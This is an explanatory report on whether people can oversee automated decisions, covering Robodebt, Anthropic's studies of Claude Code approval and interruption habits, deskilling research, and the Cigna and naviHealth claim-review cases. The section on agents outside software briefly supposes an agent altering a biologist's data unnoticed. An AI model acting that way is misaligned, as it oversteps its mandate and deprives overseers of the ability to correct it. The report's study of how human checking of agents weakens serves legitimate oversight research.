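Some employees saw the problems early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 an assistant director in the compliance branch expressed reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. That year, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

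Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw the results of Robodebt first-hand. *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, a minister's article published by the Department of Social Services, quotes her warning that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". According to The Canberra Times, she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings were ignored. Macdonald adds that other public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left.

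Staff noticed and questioned the errors but could not get the scheme changed. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself, so senior officials had a strong reason to keep the scheme. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme followed the law, and ministers cited his report to answer critics. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

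People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could do this more easily because nobody published the rulings.

In 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the government did not have the opinion finalised or act on it. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, after two people had gone to court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In 2024 an inquiry found that the department's former head had not responded sufficiently to whistleblowers and had created a culture that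 prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024).

Pressure for savings and dishonest accounts of the legal advice explain more of why the Robodebt scheme lasted so long than automation does. But under the old procedure, an officer who found that someone had been out of work for half the year could decline to raise the debt without first convincing a minister that averaging income was wrong. Once officers lost that decision, they could only try to persuade people who had reasons not to listen. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, a duty on managers to review and respond to it, and that senior executives spend some time serving the public themselves.

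### Who decides in a coding session

Software developers often have much more control over agents than the insurer's handlers do. They can usually tell an agent what to build, watch it work and reject the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

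An AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed a decision as planning if it concerned what to do, which approach to take or when the work was finished, and as execution if it concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (Braverman's "conception") and 20% of the execution decisions, and the agent made the rest.

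A person with these average shares could still make fewer than half of the decisions. In a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, for example, that person would make 15 of the 50.

Planning: 10 × 0.7 = 7

Execution: 40 × 0.2 = 8

A person may also count as the decision-maker when choosing from options that the agent wrote. In 35% of the pauses that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. As with Park's managers, who kept the final sign-off, the user makes a real choice, but only among options the agent has selected.

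People who understood the task did better. The model rated each user's expertise by how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules an account-reconciliation script had to enforce.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
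|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

A success counted as "verified" only if the model rated the person's goal as achieved and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

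Some employees gain decisions when they can use an agent instead of relying on a specialist. A lawyer who wanted software to flag missing clauses in contracts might once have explained the problem to a programmer and accepted many of the programmer's choices. Now she can direct an agent herself. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The programmer she no longer asks loses a say in the result, and perhaps the chance to warn her about errors, such as a script that would miss half the contracts.

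The study has serious limits. Anthropic was studying its own product and could not see whether anybody used the finished work. The model rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The study also left out non-interactive use, where programs run the agent without a person directing each step, which is probably how the insurer's agent works. It did not compare the same jobs before and after the agent arrived, or record whether an employer had already decided what the person should build.

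### Approving more and interrupting more

Users also choose how closely to watch an agent. At the time of Anthropic's earlier study, published in February 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

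Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may reasonably intervene less if the agent needs less help.

The same figures could also mean less supervision. Over 100 turns of ten actions each, someone who approves each action by hand has 1,000 chances to refuse one before it happens. If she approves everything automatically, she has no such chances and can step in only if she happens to be watching. Even at the higher rate, people let 91% of turns run without interruption. Not all interruptions were corrections, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing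 too much.

How much people lose by giving up those 1,000 chances depends on whether they were really using them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved nearly all requests for permission but rejected proposed plans much more often. This makes the loss of step-by-step approval seem less serious and suggests that people exercise more judgement over plans. It does not show that they interrupt at the right moments. To find out, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong and whether the user stopped them. They would also need to follow the same users over time, because people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start. Finally, they would need to check whether the users who interrupt are the same ones who approve everything automatically.

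In August 2026, Anthropic began having an automated check, rather than the user, approve actions by default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Individual users can change the setting, but a company's administrators can choose the default for all staff. Garner Health, a customer, made automatic checking the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic now writes most of the rules for which actions count as safe, and administrators decide whether staff start with those rules or with their own judgement.

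### Beyond software

Most of this evidence comes from software development, where mistakes are unusually easy to find because a developer can run the code, test it and compare versions before releasing anything. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, and sometimes as much expertise as doing the work. A claims handler checking an agent's decision to refuse a claim, for example, has to read the policy and the file, and perhaps phone the customer, which is most of the job the agent took over.

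The February study also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, while customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The estimate was 67% for actions with complex goals and 87% for those with the simplest goals. The data do not show whether the person involved was a front-line employee, a specialist or the engineer who built the agent.

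Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They point out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue it, and that a small mistake can spread through a workflow because agents act quickly and across many systems. A biologist in such a laboratory may still decide which question to study but not know that the agent altered some of the data.

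Scientists and developers at least tend to choose their own goals, but the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to explain loan decisions they had neither planned nor made. The insurer's claims handlers are more like these bankers than like developers who use coding agents. To give handlers as much say in planning as developers have, the insurer would have to let them help write the agent's instructions, decide which claims it may settle alone, and reject its approach before it pays or refuses any claim.

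## Can people notice errors in work they no longer do?

The insurer's handlers may still reverse any of the agent's decisions, but they no longer assess claims themselves. A handler could miss a wrong refusal because she has forgotten how to assess a claim, isn't paying attention, or has decided that checking isn't worth the effort. The log would show the same unreversed refusal in all three cases, but a refresher course would help only if she had forgotten how to assess claims.

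### Lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process partly because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator now gets hardly any practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Their position paper relies on other researchers' experiments, many of which used older technology.

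Some of the most detailed evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers tested hand skills by removing the autopilot and then also the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls. They tested reasoning by having the pilots navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. They also introduced three instrument failures after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally flag them.

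Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both aids off, but the group's control of the aircraft was mostly intact. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognising failed instruments. Casner and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1971 experiment. After four months without flying, its pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

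The simulator study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill these 16 had lost. The gap between their manual flying and their reasoning is still bad news for the insurer, because assessing a claim is nearly all reasoning. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to score lower on the reasoning tasks. Following the machine's work closely may therefore help preserve reasoning skill, although inattentive pilots may reason less well to begin with.

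### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on AI comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced software in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. The software was on for some days and off for others, and the researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

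Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the study is better evidence of weak attention than of lost skill, although many people read it as proof that AI makes doctors forget their skills. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma by the spring.

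The software may also not be the cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The patients' average age and sex ratio changed slightly, and although the researchers adjusted for both, the patients may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so they could not tell whether busier doctors were hurrying. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a smaller share than before it was introduced. That could mean the doctors had become careless, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

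In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested another reading, "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish team replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

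A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of it. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas, so the levels in the table are not comparable between the two countries.

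| Doctors | When they worked unaided again | Detection before AI | Detection unaided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | On days when the software was off, while still using it on others | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | After the software had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | After the software had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, but the trial included so few doctors that it could have missed a real effect. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge.

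A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, tracked doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but points out that the software's developers were among the study's authors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So it is too early to say that AI causes doctors to lose this skill. Doctors whose software highlights a spot on a screen also still do most of the procedure, whereas the insurer's handlers have given up the whole assessment.

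### Attention when almost everything is right

Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a reliable machine for long. Laboratory work going back to the 1940s had convinced her that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Casner and colleagues interrupted their pilots roughly every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20.0% of the time when the autopilot was on, and 6.9% of the time when they flew by hand with no flight director.

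Rare errors are harder to notice, even for someone looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures, resembling X-rays of luggage, for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner on each picture. If the 30% rate applied at the insurer, a handler reading 1,000 decisions with ten errors would miss about three, even if she knew the policy by heart. The exact rate shouldn't be assumed to hold for claim files, but she would tend to miss a larger share of errors as the agent improved and errors became rarer.

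People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face a similar problem. They can receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. This may be one reason Claude Code users approved nearly every request, but attentive users would also do so if nearly all the requests were fine.

Automation bias can affect even attentive people. If a claims handler reads the agent's fluent reasons for refusing a claim before opening the file, she may judge the file by those reasons and not look for problems the agent didn't mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the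 tests don't detect its mistake.

Merely expecting help can change how people examine images. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

People may also become less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 168 people who answered reading-comprehension questions. After the experimenters took the AI away, those who had used it solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more of them. People don't lose the ability to read in one sitting, so the result seems to reflect reduced effort. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat every drop in unaided performance as a lost skill.

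### When checking does not pay

A skilled, alert worker may still choose not to check. Suppose a handler values the time and effort of checking a decision at 1 and the benefit of catching an error at 20, perhaps because it earns her praise or spares her an angry phone call.

Agent wrong 10% of the time: 0.10 × 20 − 1 = +1

Agent wrong 1% of the time: 0.01 × 20 − 1 = −0.8

Checking is worthwhile for her only in the first case. If she recognises every error she looks at, the break-even error rate is 5%. If she recognises 60% of them, as in the earlier examples, a check is worth 12 times the error rate, so she will stop checking once the agent is wrong less than about 8.3% of the time.

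| Agent's error rate | Her gain from each check | Does she check? | Errors left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.20 | Yes | 40 |
| 8% | −0.04 | No | 80 |
| 4% | −0.52 | No | 40 |
| 1% | −0.88 | No | 10 |

In this example, lowering the agent's error rate from 10% to 8% doubles the number of errors that nobody corrects. That number returns to its original level only when the error rate falls to 4%. At 1%, the insurer's customers are better off than at the start, even though nobody is checking. So decisions can improve even when people stop checking. The loss of checking matters most when an agent is good enough for people to stop checking but still makes many mistakes, or when the few remaining mistakes do serious harm.

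The 20 counts only the benefit to the handler. A wrong refusal might cost the customer 500. A check at the 1% error rate would then be worth 3 to customers on average (0.01 × 0.6 × 500), which outweighs the effort it takes her, but she would still have no reason of her own to do it. A time target would make each check more of a burden and lead her to stop checking sooner.

Losing practice further weakens the incentive to check. If the handler's skill faded until she recognised only 40% of errors, her break-even rate would rise to 12.5%, and she would stop checking even the original agent. With less practice, her skill would presumably fade even more.

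Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) model this problem formally in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer decides whether the worker or the AI has the final say, and the worker decides how much effort to put into finding out which option is best. A more reliable AI gives the worker less reason to make that effort. An employer who needs the effort may do better to leave the decision with the worker, spend less on making the AI reliable, or even choose a biased AI. A biased AI can help when the worker is able to learn something the AI does not know, but will look for it only if the answer might change the decision.

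Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) tested a similar prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave a random subset recommendations from an AI and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply accept the recommended candidate. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

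Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random, so the experiment is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison in Poland. It does not fully separate incentive from attention, since recruiters would spend less time on an application whether they saw little point in checking or their minds had wandered. The recruiters were also working for a researcher rather than for an employer who would have to work with the person they chose. And the "better" AI still made many mistakes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people check agents that are nearly always right.

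### Where future overseers learn

Bainbridge noticed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand. The plants depended on skills that later operators would have no chance to learn. The insurer's handlers likewise assessed claims for years before it introduced the agent, but their replacements will not have that experience.

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared how surgeons in training learned open and robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals. Open surgery needs several pairs of hands, so the trainee takes part throughout and gradually does more. With the robot, a senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console. Senior surgeons worked faster and more safely without the trainee, so many trainees ended up mostly watching, although no one had decided to stop teaching them. They qualified with the formal right to operate the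 robot but little ability to do so. A minority did become skilled, by specialising in robotics very early, rehearsing with recordings and simulators, and taking on operations with less supervision than the rules intended.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

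The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin report 17%. It was also not significantly faster. The widest gap was in debugging questions, which is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code have to find its faults. Programmers without AI made more mistakes, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them, which sometimes required learning how the library worked.

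How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
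| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The trial also lasted about an hour, and nobody needed to know Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin plausibly expect a coding agent to do more harm than a chat assistant because it demands even less of the user, but they did not test this.

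For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Experienced staff worried about what the report calls a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One engineer explained that people hunting for a difficult bug learn how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that they miss this learning when Claude goes straight to the bug.

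Mentoring may suffer too. One person said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". The same engineer thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of interviewees said collaboration in their teams hadn't changed. Anthropic's employees answered under their own names about their employer's product, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore more useful for showing what can happen than how often it happens.

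Firms may also hire fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used American payroll records up to mid-2025. It found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The study controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, such as higher interest rates, but firms may have had other reasons to cut junior posts in particular. The data also come from before most firms could give agents whole workflows.

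An employer that stopped training people might not notice the effect for years. Suppose the insurer has ten experienced handlers, one leaves each year, and a beginner needs five years to become as good. After five years without hiring beginners, the insurer still has five experts and may not notice a shortage. If it starts hiring beginners again at that point, the last expert will leave just as the first beginner is ready, and the newcomers will have had fewer and fewer people to teach them.

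### What AI can teach, and what people can afford to forget

AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After the software was removed, their rate was about the same as before they had it, once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The software clearly helped these doctors find polyps, but it is less clear that they learned to find more without it.

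Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI had made possible for them. In 36.9% of cases, they described work they could not do before. They reported learning new skills, and also wrote down what they knew about good code so that the AI could follow it. Writing down a standard can make a person think harder about it. But people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and a developer who can now build a web page with an agent may not be able to tell whether it is secure.

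How people used AI again appeared to matter in a long-run study of programmers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI and watch contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. Two programmers can hand in equally good work with AI but have very different skills without it, so a manager who sees only finished work could easily promote the less skilled one to supervise an agent.

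Some skills may not be worth keeping. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when new languages began handling computer memory and most programmers stopped learning how it worked. One admitted to losing skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore". Another saw no sense in worrying about getting rusty, because coding would never go back to how it was.

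Forgetting a skill weakens oversight only if someone needs that skill to recognise an error that nothing else would catch. If the software's arithmetic is reliable, a claims handler can safely forget how to work out the depreciation on a carpet, but she still needs to remember what "sudden" has meant in past disputes about leaking pipes, because no calculation would show that the agent had got it wrong. People often learn the second kind of skill while practising the first, as handlers did when they read the files while pricing carpets.

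### A study that could separate the causes

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used the language model gpt-4o-mini to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents take part in 2,078 job tasks. They classed 21.3% of the scenarios as "capability erosion", and most of these involved workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of 450 scenarios from their own jobs at an average of 4.03 out of 5.

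A model wrote these scenarios about possible futures, so the percentages don't show how often anything happened to real workers. The scenarios are most useful as a list of things to measure. In 97% of the capability-erosion scenarios, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing one. This partly follows from the definitions, because if an agent replaces the worker, nobody is left in the scenario to lose a skill. The insurer's handlers fall between assistance and replacement, since the agent has taken over their task but they are still supposed to catch its mistakes.

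To test whether people can notice errors in work they no longer do, a large employer could randomly assign teams to one of three arrangements for at least three years. Some teams would keep assessing claims themselves, others would assess them with an agent's help, and the rest would only supervise an agent. Each group would include both new and experienced staff. The researchers would plant known errors in the files and remove any missed errors before they affected a customer.

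They would test people in two ways. Once a year, everyone would sit an exam without AI, with plenty of time, a reward for accuracy and a warning that the files contained many errors. The exam would measure their ability to notice errors, and the errors planted in their daily work would measure how many they noticed in practice. Suppose the supervising teams find 80% of errors in the first exam and 50% in daily work, then 60% and 30% two years later.

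Fall in the exam: 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points

Gap between exam and daily work after two years: 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points

If the teams that still assess claims score 80% throughout, the 20-point fall is probably due to lost practice. The 30-point gap comes from weak attention, weak incentives or both. To separate these causes, the researchers could pay a random half of the supervisors for each error they catch and, separately, vary the number of planted errors. If the bonus raised the daily figure from 30% to 40%, at least some supervisors had been able to find more errors but had not thought it worth the effort. If supervisors found a larger share of errors when errors were common, even when the bonus made checking worthwhile, the rarity of errors would be part of the problem.

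The newcomers' results would matter most in the long run. If those who had only supervised an agent did as well in the third exam as those who had assessed claims themselves, Bainbridge's worry about later generations would look exaggerated, at least for insurance claims. If they did much worse, the insurer would know that its oversight depended on people who had assessed claims themselves, and that it was no longer training such people.

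## What stops employees from questioning a machine decision

Suppose the agent refuses a claim for a burst pipe, and one of the insurer's claims handlers thinks the policy probably covers it. To challenge the refusal, she needs time to read the file and some idea of why the agent refused. She may also have to accept a worse performance score, risk being blamed if she is wrong, and find somebody willing to act on her objection.

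Outsiders seldom learn what happens to staff in this position, but journalists obtained internal documents from two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth. Both insurers used software much simpler than today's agents, and both dispute the journalists' accounts.

### Too little time to look

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for some common tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on each bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. Cigna pays the bills that match and sends the rest to its medical directors, doctors it employs to review claims. Many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

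ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated the process with The Capitol Forum in 2023. According to internal records they saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours

Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, which left them no chance to become suspicious. One described getting through 50 in ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases, so anyone who stopped to read a file would have looked slow.

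The savings depended on this speed. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A proper review costing more than that would have wiped out the saving.

Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations". In a longer reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It maintains that medical directors review the claims that don't match. It adds that the check happens after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, and that doctors have no incentive to refuse claims.

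The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's figure of 300,000 refusals. If those refusals were the other 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months. But the 94% figure does not show how carefully doctors reviewed the refused claims, and nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

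### No reasons to argue with

Even an employee who has time to question a machine decision needs to be able to check the reasons for it. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

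Only the lung radiologists consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to "AI interrogation practices", meaning that these radiologists related the tool's conclusions to their own. For example, a radiologist might look again at the place the tool had marked and try to work out what had triggered the mark. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not inform their final decisions.

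It is harder to tell why only one group made the effort. The type of output may partly explain it, since a mark on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look, while an estimated bone age is only a number. It cannot be the whole explanation, because mammography software usually marks places too. The study covered only three departments, so it cannot separate the effects of the tool, the workload and local habits. It does show that people can sometimes test an unexplained result if they have the original evidence and are willing to spend time on it. The insurer's handler could do the same with the claim file.

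Some results are hard to test because employees can't see the data behind them. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to forecast how long patients leaving hospital would need in a nursing home, by comparing each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describe a case manager who entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The software forecast 17 days. The case manager doubted the forecast but had no way to find out who the similar patients were or whether they had received the right amount of care.

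### Targets that reward agreement

NaviHealth managed this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its case managers ran the software, gathered the medical records, and recommended either more time in the nursing home or an end to payment. A doctor at the company made the final decision.

The documents Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' total stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. If the software forecast 100 days for ten patients combined, they could stay no more than 101. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If the forecast for each of the 27 was 17 days, the margin was tiny:

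27 × 17 = 459 days forecast

1% of 459 = 4.6 extra days for all 27 patients

A single patient who needed another five days of intravenous antibiotics would put the case manager over the target, unless somebody else left early.

A case manager could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, every patient stays exactly as long as necessary, and about two-thirds leave within six days of the forecast date.

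| Patients | Days forecast | Extra days allowed | Typical chance variation in the total | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (one case manager) | 459 | 4.6 | 31 days | 44% |
| 10,000 (a whole company) | 170,000 | 1,700 | 600 days | 0.2% |

A 1% margin could be a reasonable way for a large company to check whether stays are getting too long, but whether one case manager stays within it depends mostly on luck. The easiest way for a case manager to improve the odds is to stop asking for extensions.

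A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. But Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said her supervisors had held her personally to the 3% target and then the 1% target. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. Other former employees said that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining.

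UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. Ross and Herman interviewed only a handful of former employees, who may have been unhappier than most. But a staff presentation that tracked case managers' results against the 1% target each month supports their claim that managers watched the figure closely. Several of the former employees thought the software was useful and objected only to its forecast being treated as a deadline.

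### Where the lawsuits stand

Customers sued both companies in 2023. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining legal claims depend on whether it kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who made recommendations. It must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict. These records may show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with the forecast. UnitedHealth says the case rests on a faulty premise because it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage.

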